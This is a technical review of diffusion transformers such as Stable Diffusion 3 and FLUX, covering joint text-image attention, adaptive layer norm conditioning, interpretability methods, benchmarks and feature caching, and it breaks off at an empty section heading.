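# Interpreting Diffusion Transformers and Joint Text-Image Attention

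## The models: from U-Nets to joint attention (2022–2024)

A diffusion transformer is a neural network that generates an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. It uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, instead of the convolutional U-Net used in earlier image generators. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image are diffusion transformers that turn the prompt into one sequence of vectors and the unfinished image into another, then pass both through the same attention operation. Interpretability researchers study this operation to learn where a word starts to control a region of the image, which layers the result depends on, and what the text vectors contain once they have mixed with the image.

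Researchers came to these questions with expectations from the U-Net, and many of their experiments repeat U-Net experiments on the new architecture. They have to check each old result separately, because the new architecture changes the part of the model they studied in the U-Net.

### From noise to image

During training, a diffusion model receives clean images mixed with Gaussian noise and learns to separate the two. In the older formulation, which Peebles and Xie (2022) still used in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, the network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use *rectified flow* instead. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), the Stability AI team behind Stable Diffusion 3, set it out in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. The mixing follows a straight line:

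x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The derivative with respect to t is the velocity, ε − x_0, and this is what the network learns to predict from x_t, t and the prompt. To generate an image, the sampler starts from fresh noise at t = 1, asks the network for the velocity v, and takes a small step against it:

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · v

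It repeats this until t reaches 0. One step would be enough if the learned paths were straight, but they bend because many different images are compatible with the same noisy input and the network can only predict an average over them. Esser and colleagues used 50 steps as their reference, and their largest model lost 2.71% of its CLIP score (an automatic measure of how well image and text match) when they cut the steps to 5.

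Prediction is hardest at the middle timesteps. At t = 1 the input holds no trace of the image, so the network can do no better than predict the average image, and at t = 0 it can do no better than predict the average noise. Esser and colleagues therefore sampled middle values of t more often during training. Of the 61 formulations they compared, this one had the best average rank, 1.54, compared with 5.67 for rectified flow with uniform timesteps. Every block runs once per step, on inputs that range from pure noise to an almost finished image, so a claim that a block does a certain job is incomplete without a range of timesteps. The direction of time also needs checking, because Greenberg's *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) and the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) put noise at 0 and the image at 1.

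Most samplers add *classifier-free guidance*. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

v = v(no prompt) + s · (v(prompt) − v(no prompt)), with s greater than 1

This only works if the network was sometimes trained without a prompt. Esser and colleagues blanked each of their three text encoders independently about 46% of the time, so roughly one training example in ten had no text.

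### Latents, tokens and attention

All of this happens on *latents*, a compressed form of the image. A pretrained autoencoder compresses the image by a factor of 8 along each side into a grid of latents, and a decoder turns the finished latents back into pixels. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 keep 16 channels at each grid position, while the first Stable Diffusion models kept 4. The transformer then cuts the grid into patches of 2 × 2 positions and maps each patch to a vector, called a *token*, so each image token covers 16 × 16 pixels. A 512 × 512 image gives 1,024 tokens, and a 1024 × 1024 image gives 4,096. *MotifFlow* (2026), a style-transfer method for FLUX.1, works with 1,024 tokens.

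Each token has a running vector, its *residual stream*, and every block adds its output to that vector. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of their number of dimensions, gives a score. A softmax turns the scores for one query into weights that sum to 1. The *attention output* for that token is the weighted sum of all the value vectors. The layer does this in parallel in several *heads*, each with its own narrower queries, keys and values. In Stable Diffusion 3, a head has 64 dimensions and each attention layer has as many heads as the model has blocks, so the largest version, with 38 blocks, has 38 heads per layer and vectors of 2,432 numbers.

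Researchers plot the weights as attention maps, but the next layer receives the output. A token with a large weight contributes almost nothing to that output if its value vector is close to zero.

### What researchers believed about U-Nets

In the U-Net models, text entered through *cross-attention*, with image positions supplying the queries and the output of a frozen text encoder supplying the keys and values. Three results, reviewed among others in *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025), shaped how people thought about these layers. DAAM (Tang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a word's cross-attention map marks where the object appears. In Helbling and colleagues' comparison, DAAM on the U-Net model SDXL reached 78.5% accuracy on a standard segmentation dataset. Prompt-to-Prompt (Hertz and colleagues) reused the maps from one generation in another with an altered prompt,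 which produced a new appearance in the old layout. Attend-and-Excite (Chefer and colleagues) restored objects that the model had left out by adjusting the latents during sampling until the neglected word received strong attention somewhere in the image. These results led people to believe that cross-attention maps locate words and that controlling the maps controls the composition. DAAM alone would have supported only the claim about location, but the other two methods gave some support to the claim about control, because changing the maps also changed the image.

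### The diffusion transformer

Peebles and Xie showed that diffusion models do not need a U-Net. Their *Diffusion Transformer*, or DiT, is a plain stack of transformer blocks that operates on latent patches. Its sizes range from 12 blocks with 384-dimensional token vectors to 28 blocks with 1,152-dimensional ones. Image quality correlated strongly with the amount of computation. Halving the patch size, which quadruples the number of tokens but barely changes the parameter count, improved the images. The largest model reached an FID of 2.27 on 256 × 256 ImageNet images, compared with 3.60 for the best earlier diffusion model. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

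DiT generated images from a class label, such as a dog breed, and had no text input. Peebles and Xie tried several ways to feed in the label and the timestep, including cross-attention and extra tokens in the image sequence. A form of *adaptive layer norm* (AdaLN) worked best, in which a small network uses the label and the timestep to compute how to rescale every token. AdaLN receives the label as a single vector, which is enough for a class but not for a prompt like "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere", so how to feed in text remained an open question.

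Esser and colleagues introduced the *multimodal diffusion transformer* (MM-DiT), the backbone of Stable Diffusion 3. Two CLIP text encoders turn the whole prompt into a *pooled embedding*, a single vector of 2,048 numbers, which the model combines with the timestep in the AdaLN computation. Because this vector keeps only coarse information, the model also receives the prompt as a sequence of 154 tokens, 77 from the CLIP encoders and 77 from T5, a larger language model trained on text alone. These tokens enter the same attention operation as the image tokens.

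The team trained competing designs on the same captioned images. A plain DiT that concatenated text and image tokens and processed both with one set of weights did worse than a transformer that used the older cross-attention. Concatenation did better than cross-attention once each modality had its own weights. A third set of weights, to treat CLIP and T5 tokens separately, brought only a small further gain. Two sets of weights mean more parameters, so the comparison does not isolate why the separation helps.

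### One MM-DiT block, step by step

A block takes in two groups of vectors, h_image and h_text, and returns updated versions of both.

1. It normalizes the image tokens and the text tokens separately, then scales and shifts each group with numbers that AdaLN computes from the timestep and the pooled embedding.
2. It projects each group to queries, keys and values, with one set of matrices for image tokens (giving Q_image, K_image, V_image) and another for text tokens (giving Q_text, K_text, V_text). Stable Diffusion 3 also normalizes queries and keys, because without this step the scores grew until high-resolution training broke down. FLUX rotates queries and keys by angles that encode position.
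3. It concatenates the two groups into one sequence, with joint Q, K and V.
4. It computes one attention operation over the whole sequence, A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d), where d is the length of a query, and O = A V.
5. It splits O back into O_image and O_text.
6. It passes each part through its own output matrix W, multiplies by a gate g that AdaLN also supplies, and adds the result to the residual stream: h_image ← h_image + g_image · W_image O_image, and the same for text.
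7. It applies a small feed-forward network to every token by itself, again with separate weights and a gate, and adds the result.

Tokens exchange information only in step 4. Everything else in the block acts on one token at a time, so whatever passes between word and picture at the level of tokens passes through the matrix A. That matrix falls into four parts:

| | Text keys | Image keys |
|---|---|---|
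| **Image queries** | image-reads-text | image-reads-image |
| **Text queries** | text-reads-text | text-reads-image |

With these names the outputs are

O_image = A(image reads image) · V_image + A(image reads text) · V_text

O_text = A(text reads text) · V_text + A(text reads image) · V_image

The part of joint attention in which image tokens attend to text tokens is the closest relative of U-Net cross-attention, but it differs in two ways. The first difference comes from the shared softmax. If m is the total weight an image token places on text tokens, its output is m times a weighted average of text values plus (1 − m) times a weighted average of image values. In a U-Net cross-attention layer, m is always 1, so an attention map shows only how that weight is divided among the words. In joint attention, m varies between tokens, heads, layers and timesteps. A weak map for the word "dog"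 can therefore mean that another word received more weight, or that the image tokens hardly attended to text at all. Image tokens also far outnumber text tokens. At 1024 × 1024 pixels, Stable Diffusion 3 has 4,096 image tokens and 154 text tokens, so an image token that spread its attention evenly would give text 3.6% of the weight.

The other difference is that text tokens also attend to image tokens, which they did not do in U-Net cross-attention. Every U-Net layer computed the keys and values for "dog" from the same encoder output. In an MM-DiT, the text tokens take in image content at each block, so the keys and values for "dog" deep in the network depend partly on the image. Each denoising step starts again from the encoder's output, so this image content accumulates only within a single pass through the network.

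Abbreviations for the four parts are easy to misread. Some papers use "I2T" for image queries that attend to text keys. Others use it for information that moves from image to text, which happens when text queries attend to image keys. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) use arrows that follow the information, so "ref → text" means that text tokens attend to a reference image. They use "T2I" for the task of generating an image from text. "Image-reads-text" and "text-reads-image" avoid this confusion by naming the query first and the key second.

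### FLUX.1 and later models

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August 2024 without describing how it was trained, and Greenberg worked out the architecture from the public code. The vectors in FLUX.1 have 3,072 numbers each. T5 supplies up to 512 text tokens, while CLIP supplies only the pooled embedding, which affects the image only through AdaLN. The guidance strength is also an input to the network and enters through AdaLN.

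The larger novelty is a second type of block. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks. The first 19 are *double-stream* blocks, which work like the MM-DiT block above, and the other 38 are *single-stream* blocks, in which text and image tokens share one set of projections and one modulation. *ReFlex* (2025), an image-editing method, gives the same counts. Helbling and colleagues count 18 double-stream layers, but *MotifFlow* and AMD's *Flux architecture deep dive* also give 19. Some papers number the blocks from 0 to 56, while *MotifFlow* restarts at 0 with the first single-stream block, so "block 12" can mean a double-stream or a single-stream block if the type isn't stated.

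Despite their name, the 38 single-stream blocks still process text. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), the developers' paper on an editing version of the model, describes them as operating on image and text tokens together. All four parts of the attention matrix exist in every block of the network, which discards the text tokens only at the end. Two thirds of FLUX.1's blocks therefore use shared weights, the arrangement that fared poorly in Stability AI's comparison. In that comparison, however, the shared weights had to handle raw text embeddings from the first block on, whereas in FLUX.1 they take over after 19 blocks have already mixed the two kinds of token.

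Later models keep this basic design. FLUX.2 again uses double-stream blocks followed by single-stream blocks, and it can take a reference picture as a third group of tokens in the same sequence. Alibaba's Qwen-Image replaces the plain text encoder with a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. According to Ge and colleagues, its editing version passes a reference picture through Qwen2.5-VL to capture its meaning and through an autoencoder to capture its exact appearance.

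### Correlation, cause and the tools to separate them

Even if the image-reads-text map for "dog" is bright exactly where the dog appears, this layer may not have put the dog there. The region may already have looked like a dog when it reached the layer, in which case the high score between its query and the key for "dog" only reflects a match. The information may have come through an earlier block, the pooled embedding, or a different text token that had picked up "dog" by text-reads-text attention. The value vector behind the bright map may also be tiny. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing something inside the network and seeing how the image changes.

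*Ablation* means removing a component and measuring what gets worse. Esser and colleagues ablated the T5 encoder by replacing its embeddings with zeros, then asked people to compare the resulting images with the full model's. The version without T5 won 50% of comparisons on visual quality, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on rendering text, which suggests that T5 matters much more for rendering text than for visual quality.

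*Activation patching* means running the network on two inputs and copying an internal activation from one run into the other. If a property of the first run's output then appears in the second's, the activation carried that property or the property depended on it. Ge and colleagues patch text-token activations in FLUX.2 between two edits that have the same instruction but different reference images. They also start the two runs from different noise, so shared noise can't explain a resemblance between the outputs.

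*Attention knockout* blocks chosen query–key pairs, such as all attention from image tokens to text tokens, and leaves the rest of the network intact. In joint attention, the softmax redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining keys, so blocking image-to-text attention also strengthens image-to-image attention.

*Linear probing* trains a linear classifier to predict a property, such as an object's colour, from a layer's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. Probes, like attention maps, therefore provide only correlational evidence.

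Interventions also have a weakness. Removing a block gives the next one vectors unlike any it received in training, so a ruined image may reflect general breakage rather than the loss of a particular function. More specific effects are better evidence, because general breakage is unlikely to remove the dog and leave the meadow unchanged.

### The benchmarks

Two benchmarks recur in this literature because they provide checkable tests of whether an image matches its prompt. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses short prompts about objects and checks the images with an object detector. Its six categories are single objects, two objects together, counting, colours, relative position, and colour attribution, where each of two objects must have its own colour. *T2I-CompBench* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses more varied prompts to test whether models bind colours, shapes and textures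 to the right objects, and whether they correctly depict relations between objects and complex scenes.

Esser and colleagues report these GenEval scores, as fractions of images that pass. DPO is a round of fine-tuning on human preferences.

| Model | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Colour attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
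| SDXL (U-Net) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 38 blocks, 512 × 512 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| The same with DPO, 1024 × 1024 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The table leaves out single-object tests because every model in it passes at least 96% of them. Position remained hard in 2024, and the final version of Stable Diffusion 3 did worse on it than the version before preference tuning, although its overall score was higher.

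The gap in GenEval scores between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 cannot be credited entirely to joint attention, because training captions also affect the scores. Esser and colleagues trained two identical 15-block models, one on the original captions and one with machine-written captions for half of the images. The machine-written captions raised the overall GenEval score from 43.3% to 49.8% and the colour attribution score from 11.8% to 24.8%. GenEval is therefore more reliable for comparing one model before and after an intervention than for comparing different models.

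## Adaptive layer norm as a conditioning route (from 2022)

In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the prompt influences the image through both joint attention and adaptive layer norm (AdaLN). An experiment that blocks all attention to the text therefore does not remove the prompt's influence through AdaLN.

This route is older than the diffusion transformer. GANs, an earlier type of image generator, used it, and so did some U-Nets. SDXL fed in a pooled CLIP embedding this way, as Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*.

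### How AdaLN changes a token

AdaLN starts from a conditioning vector c. Budny, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers*, write it as the sum of two small networks' outputs, one for the pooled prompt embedding p and one for the timestep t:

c = MLP_p(p) + MLP_t(t)

Each block then projects c to a scale, a shift and a gate, with one number per channel in each. Ordinary layer norm, LN, subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. AdaLN adjusts the normalized token and passes it to F, which is either the attention layer or the feed-forward network. In the form that *AnyPhoto* (2026) gives for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX:

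x̃ = (1 + scale) ⊙ LN(x) + shift

x ← x + gate ⊙ F(x̃)

The symbol ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. When scale and shift are zero, the first line is ordinary layer norm. The gate sets how much of F's output enters the residual stream, so a gate near zero almost switches that layer off for the current prompt and timestep. The gate can also strengthen one channel without changing the others, which matters for the extreme channel values that *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) manipulates.

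A DiT block needs six of these vectors, three for attention and three for the feed-forward network. An MM-DiT block needs twelve, because text and image tokens each have their own set. In the largest Stable Diffusion 3, with 2,432 channels, that is 29,184 numbers per block. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *DiT-Air* that the projections producing these vectors hold a third of the block parameters. When they trained an MM-DiT with one AdaLN projection shared by all layers, the model shrank from 902 million to 631 million parameters and the differences in image quality stayed within the error bounds, so separate modulation for every block seems unnecessary, at least at that size.

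### What one vector can control

AdaLN gives every image token in a block the same scale, shift and gate. Peebles and Xie noted that it was the only one of their conditioning methods restricted to applying the same function to all tokens. Two tokens with identical vectors before modulation therefore still have identical vectors after it. AdaLN can raise contrast everywhere or push all tokens towards a photographic style, but it can't make the left half of the image a cube and the right half a sphere unless something else has already made the two halves different.

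In practice, tokens differ in their noise, their positions and what earlier blocks have added to them. If a channel is large only in tokens that already depict hair, scaling that channel mainly changes the hair. A global vector can thus have a local effect, with the tokens determining where it occurs. *AnyPhoto*, a method for generating several recognizable people in chosen places, instead modulates only the tokens aligned with each person's location, using an embedding of that person's face.

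Budny and colleagues stress that adaLN also has no access to the unfinished image, so its modulation is fixed for a given prompt and timestep. The scales and gates therefore can't respond if an object is missing halfway through sampling, though attention can.

### The 2022 comparison and zero initialization

Peebles and Xie trained their largest model with four ways of supplying the timestep and class label. *In-context conditioning* appended both to the image sequence as extra tokens. Cross-attention gave every block an extra attention layer that attended to the timestep and label. Plain AdaLN computed only scales and shifts. *AdaLN-Zero* added the gate and initialized the projection so that every gate started at zero. The table gives their results on 256 × 256 ImageNet images after 400,000 training steps, without guidance.

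| Conditioning | FID (lower is better) | Compute per forward pass (Gflops) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 35.24 | 119.4 | 449 |
| Cross-attention | 26.14 | 137.6 | 598 |
| AdaLN | 25.21 | 118.6 | 600 |
| AdaLN-Zero | 19.47 | 118.6 | 675 |

With its gates at zero, a block adds nothing to the residual stream, so all 28 blocks of a new network initially return their input unchanged. The weights inside F receive no gradient while the gate is zero, so they can't change until training moves the gate away from zero. Researchers had already found that starting this way helps convolutional networks, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as important for stable training.

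Most of AdaLN-Zero's lead over cross-attention comes from the step from plain AdaLN to AdaLN-Zero, which improved FID by 5.7 points. Plain AdaLN beat cross-attention by less than one point at almost the same parameter count. The step to AdaLN-Zero added gates and 75 million parameters along with the zero initialization, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the initialization. Peebles and Xie also don't describe zero-initialized gates for the cross-attention or in-context models. The result is good evidence for AdaLN-Zero as a whole, but weaker evidence that modulation is a better way to supply a condition than attention. The comparison also used only class labels and timesteps as conditions.

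### How compact the conditioning vector is

Even for class labels, the conditioning vector varies surprisingly little from one class to another. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in six class-conditional models. The average cosine similarity between classes ranged from 0.90 in the original DiT to above 0.99 in REPA, the highest of the six. Only about 10 to 20 of the 1,152 dimensions had a substantial magnitude.

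They then zeroed dimensions in REPA. Removing the 448 smallest at every step barely changed FID, from 7.17 to 7.21. Removing the 762 smallest raised FID to 9.22 and cut the Inception Score, a measure of how recognizable and varied the images are, from 176 to 125. That is a larger loss than the paper's phrase "largely unaffected" suggests. Removing the eight largest destroyed the images and raised FID to 524.

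Much of the similarity may come from the timestep embedding. Each vector is the sum of a class embedding and a timestep embedding, and the comparison holds the timestep fixed. If the timestep part is much longer than the class part, all the sums point in nearly the same direction, however distinct the classes are. Pham and colleagues report that U-Nets show similar redundancy once timestep embeddings are included, which fits this explanation. The collapse after removing eight dimensions is ambiguous for the same reason, since a network without information about the noise level would fail for every class. Pham and colleagues do find that the large dimensions also hold most of the variation between classes. A small difference between two conditioning vectors can evidently be enough to change which animal the model generates.

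### Removing the prompt summary

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replace DiT's class label with the pooled CLIP embedding. Several later models, including Qwen-Image, Sana and the video model Wan, drop the pooled embedding and compute c from the timestep alone. Starodubcev and colleagues found no strict justification for that choice in earlier work, so they tested it.

They set the pooled embedding to zero in two fast models, FLUX schnell and HiDream-Fast, and left the text tokens in place. For comparison, they removed the main source of text tokens (T5 in FLUX schnell and the language model Llama in HiDream-Fast). They used 1,000 short prompts of 10 tokens and 1,000 long ones of 77. ImageReward in the table is a model trained to predict human preferences. Higher is better for both measures.

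| Model and prompts | Version | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell, short | complete | 30.1 | 6.2 |
| | without pooled CLIP | 29.0 | 4.5 |
| | without T5 | 28.9 | 1.5 |
| FLUX schnell, long | complete | 33.1 | 10.3 |
| | without pooled CLIP | 32.8 | 10.4 |
| | without T5 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| HiDream-Fast, short | complete | 30.3 | 7.9 |
| | without pooled CLIP | 30.3 | 8.1 |
| | without Llama | 20.2 | −21.5 |
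| HiDream-Fast, long | complete | 32.9 | 12.8 |
| | without pooled CLIP | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| | without Llama | 16.8 | −20.8 |

Removing the pooled embedding has no measurable effect in HiDream-Fast. In FLUX schnell, images for long prompts look nearly the same without it, but for short prompts removing it lowers the CLIP score almost as much as removing T5 does. CLIP score may overstate the pooled embedding's importance, since the embedding also comes from CLIP, and ImageReward falls much more when T5 is removed. Still, FLUX schnell without T5 produces images that match short prompts fairly well, so the pooled vector must carry much of those prompts' content.

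A vector of zeros is also an unusual input, so some of the damage on short prompts may come from that rather than from missing information. Swapping in the embedding of an unrelated prompt would help separate the two causes. The null results don't have this problem, because an unusual input should make images worse, and those images didn't get worse.

The same held for editing in FLUX.1 Kontext, where removing the pooled embedding left the match between text and edited image at 29.3. Starodubcev and colleagues also added a pooled embedding to COSMOS, a model built without one, by training a small network and keeping everything else frozen. Human judges saw no improvement and preferred the original model's output for complexity.

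### Modulation guidance

Starodubcev and colleagues then amplified the signal. *Modulation guidance* takes a positive prompt p₊ and a negative prompt p₋ and shifts the conditioning vector by the difference between them:

ĉ = c(p, t) + w · (c(p₊, t) − c(p₋, t))

This resembles classifier-free guidance, but it acts on the small vector that feeds AdaLN rather than on the network's prediction. It needs no extra pass through the transformer, and it works in distilled models that don't use classifier-free guidance. If c is the sum of a prompt part and a timestep part, the timestep parts cancel in the brackets, so the method adds the same direction at every step. The user's prompt doesn't affect that direction unless the user builds it into p₊.

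The shift changed the length of a person's hair when the pair was "long hair" and "short hair", and the style of the whole car when the pair was "modern car" and "old car". To improve images generally, Starodubcev and colleagues used "Ultra-detailed, photorealistic, cinematic" against "Low-res, flat, cartoonish", with w = 3 and no shift in the first few blocks. Applying the same w in every block could override the prompt.

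Human judges compared the guided images with those from the unmodified models on 128 prompts, with two images per prompt. The table shows how often they preferred the guided image, in percent, so 50 means no difference. A higher figure for defects means fewer defects.

| Model | Relevance to prompt | Aesthetics | Complexity | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell | 48 | 72 | 78 | 48 |
| FLUX dev | 44 | 56 | 69 | 52 |
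| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 50 | 62 | 70 | 47 |
| HiDream | 49 | 60 | 80 | 46 |
| COSMOS with added embedding | 50 | 60 | 70 | 45 |

The gains are in appearance and detail, as expected from a signal that acts on all tokens alike. More specific prompt pairs also helped FLUX schnell on GenEval, where counting rose from 56 to 65, colour from 79 to 86 and position from 25 to 30. Starodubcev and colleagues nevertheless list as a limitation that the method can't make images follow the prompt more accurately. For counting, at least, the positive prompt repeats the number and object from the user's prompt, so guidance sends part of that prompt through AdaLN a second time and amplifies it.

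The layer schedule mattered for these narrower goals. With the shift applied equally in all blocks, judges preferred the guided images in 48% of comparisons for hands and 50% for counting. The best of four other schedules reached 59% and 61%. The main results report these same figures, which are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best-performing settings.

To test whether modulation guidance has the same effect as adding a few adjectives to the prompt, Starodubcev and colleagues had a language model add such adjectives. Judges preferred modulation guidance to the longer prompts in 55% of comparisons for aesthetics and 62% for complexity, and combining the two worked better still. Guidance also strengthened edits in FLUX.1 Kontext, where an automatic judge's score for changes of material rose from 66 to 79 while its score for preserving the original stayed at 93.

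How the shift takes effect is less clear. After guidance towards realistic hands, attention to the word "hands" and related words increased. AdaLN rescales the vectors from which attention computes its queries and keys, so the two routes are not independent, and a change in c can alter which words the image tokens attend to. The attention maps don't establish that this change in attention repaired the hands.

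### A learned correction

Budny and colleagues steer AdaLN with a small trained transformer instead of a hand-written pair of prompts. The transformer takes the unfinished image, the pooled embedding, the timestep and the existing modulation, and outputs a correction to every scale, shift and gate. They train it using scores from HPSv2.1, another model of human preference, and keep Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium frozen. On 1,632 test prompts, the correction raised the HPSv2.1 score from 29.15 to 29.97 and a separate aesthetic score from 6.02 to 6.22, but each image took about 20% longer to generate.

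The first of these gains is partly expected, because the system was trained on the same score used to measure it. Corrections in the first half of sampling gave the best HPSv2.1 score, 29.97, but the lowest CLIP score, 32.50. Corrections in the second half gave the highest CLIP score, 33.17, but an HPSv2.1 score of 27.75, which is below the unmodified model. The early corrections had the larger visible effect, and recognizable objects appeared sooner. So AdaLN can steer more than an image's surface appearance, though improving one measure often worsened another.

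### Redundant or underused

The removal tests support the view that the pooled embedding is redundant. With a detailed prompt, the text tokens already supply what it contains, and models without it follow prompts about as well. The guidance results support the view that designers gave up a useful control by removing it. These findings are compatible, because the network can clearly respond to the pooled embedding even when it can follow the prompt without it.

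COSMOS is the most informative case because its transformer never saw a pooled embedding in training, yet it responded to guidance once a small added network translated CLIP embeddings into shifts of c. To train that network, Starodubcev and colleagues had to withhold the prompt from the text tokens, which forced the information through AdaLN. Guidance therefore mainly exploits the sensitivity of AdaLN, which all these models need for the timestep anyway, rather than prompt knowledge stored in the pooled embedding. The learned correction also supports this, since it changes the modulation directly and takes the image as an additional input.

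The evidence better supports the view that the pooled embedding's information about the prompt is mostly redundant, and that AdaLN is underused as a means of control. The pooled embedding is less redundant in FLUX with short prompts, and many interpretability experiments use short prompts. If a researcher blocks every text token in FLUX and the image still shows a dog, they would need to rule out the pooled embedding as the source before concluding that the image tokens had already stored the word.

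## What feature caching shows about redundancy (from 2024)

A diffusion transformer runs the same blocks dozens of times on inputs that change only a little from one step to the next. To save time, *feature caching* takes advantage of this by storing a layer's output at one step and reusing it at later steps. Caching also works as an experiment on the network, because if a stored output can replace a fresh one without visible harm, the fresh computation was nearly redundant at that step.

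Feature caching began with U-Nets. DeepCache, which *A Survey on Cache Methods in Diffusion Models* (2025) counts among the earliest methods, reused slowly changing features from the U-Net's main branch. It could not be applied directly to plain diffusion transformers, which lack the skip connections it relied on, but these models also show similarity between steps. *CorGi* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that in both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, predictions at neighbouring steps differed only slightly after the first few steps.

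### Reuse at a fixed interval

The simplest cache has one setting, the interval N. The model runs in full at one step and stores the output of every attention and feed-forward layer. For the next N − 1 steps, it skips those layers and uses the stored outputs. With 50 steps and N = 5, the model runs in full 10 times, at steps 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 46. This saves 4/5 of the computation, or (N − 1)/N in general. The image still changes during the steps that use stored outputs, because the sampler keeps subtracting the predicted velocity.

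What this reveals about the layers depends on what the cache stores. Suppose it stores only the network's final output, the velocity v. Five equal steps with the same v give

x − Δ·v − Δ·v − Δ·v − Δ·v − Δ·v = x − 5Δ·v

which is one step five times as long. Such a cache shows only that the sampler could have taken fewer steps. A cache inside the network is not exactly equivalent, since the current latents still enter the residual stream, but the same model with fewer steps remains the right comparison.

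By that standard, the results for plain reuse are mixed. In *From Reusing to Forecasting*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested FORA, which caches attention and feed-forward outputs, on FLUX.1-dev. With N = 3, ImageReward fell from 0.99 to 0.92. Running FLUX for 17 steps took slightly less compute and scored 0.93. On the video model HunyuanVideo, the VBench score was 80.7 for the full 50 steps, 78.8 with FORA and 78.7 for an 11-step run.

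Reuse looked much better on PixArt-α, an image model with cross-attention that takes 20 steps by default. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Diffusion Transformers with Token-wise Feature Caching*, report that halving its steps raised FID from 28.1 to 37.5, while FORA with N = 2 raised it only to 29.7. FORA also did somewhat better than cutting steps on the class-conditional DiT. But for FLUX and HunyuanVideo at 50 steps, plain reuse works mostly because the schedule has more steps than the model needs, so it is weak evidence about particular layers.

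### Forecasting instead of reuse

Reuse treats a feature as constant between full passes. Liu and colleagues projected the features of successive steps onto a few dimensions and found that they follow smooth paths. Their method, TaylorSeer, extends the path. Let F(t) be a layer's output at step t, with t counting down towards the finished image, and let full passes occur every N steps. The forecast for k steps ahead is

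F_pred(t − k) = F(t) + Σ (from i = 1 to m) [ΔⁱF(t) / (i! · Nⁱ)] · (−k)ⁱ

Here ΔF(t) = F(t + N) − F(t), Δ² is the difference between two such differences, and so on. This is a Taylor expansion that estimates the derivatives from stored features. At order m = 0 the sum is empty, which leaves plain reuse. At order 1 the forecast is a straight line:

F_pred(t − k) = F(t) + (k/N) · (F(t) − F(t + N))

Suppose one channel of a feature was 2.0 at t = 40 and 2.5 at t = 35, with N = 5. Reusing the last value gives 2.5 at each of the next four steps, while extending the straight line gives 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9.

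Liu and colleagues varied the order and interval on DiT. The table gives FID, where lower is better. DiT's FID is 2.32 when it computes all 50 steps.

| Order of forecast | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reuse) | 3.55 | 6.58 | 12.67 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 3.05 | 4.29 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.79 | 3.66 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 2.78 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 2.78 | 3.63 |

Every row skips the same amount of computation, so the differences come from how the cache fills the gaps. At N = 7, extrapolating features along a straight line removes about four fifths of the damage caused by reusing them, so DiT's features keep moving in roughly the same direction over a few steps. Results don't improve beyond order 3, perhaps because the features' paths have no finer bends, or because full passes seven steps apart are too sparse to estimate them.

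On FLUX.1-dev, a first-order forecast with N = 6 scored 0.995 on ImageReward with a fifth of the computation. Time per image fell less, from 17.2 to 4.9 seconds. On HunyuanVideo, a first-order forecast with N = 5 scored 79.9, more than a point above the 11-step run. Forecasting clearly beats taking fewer steps, so it provides better evidence than plain reuse does. A sampler that extrapolates the velocity might still achieve some of the same gain, but the comparisons on these two models don't include one.

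A Taylor forecast is a weighted sum of past features, with weights fixed by the formula. To test how well the best possible weights could do, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Formulas*, fitted the final-layer feature at each of 50 steps as a weighted sum of the features from all earlier steps. At about 90% of steps, the error was less than 5% of the feature's length. This accuracy is an upper bound for a forecast, because the fit uses the feature it is supposed to predict, and late steps have dozens of earlier features to draw on.

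Shen and colleagues then learned one set of weights from 50 images and used it to cut FLUX.1-dev's computation by a factor of 4.55. The same weights work for new prompts, so the final features must evolve similarly across prompts. *MG-Cache* (2026) likewise finds that the size of the change in the final output hardly depends on the prompt, although changes inside the layers do. Feature dimensions also behave differently from one another, and *Let Features Decide Their Own Solvers* (2025) reports that using a single forecasting rule for all of them is often unstable.

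### Early and late steps

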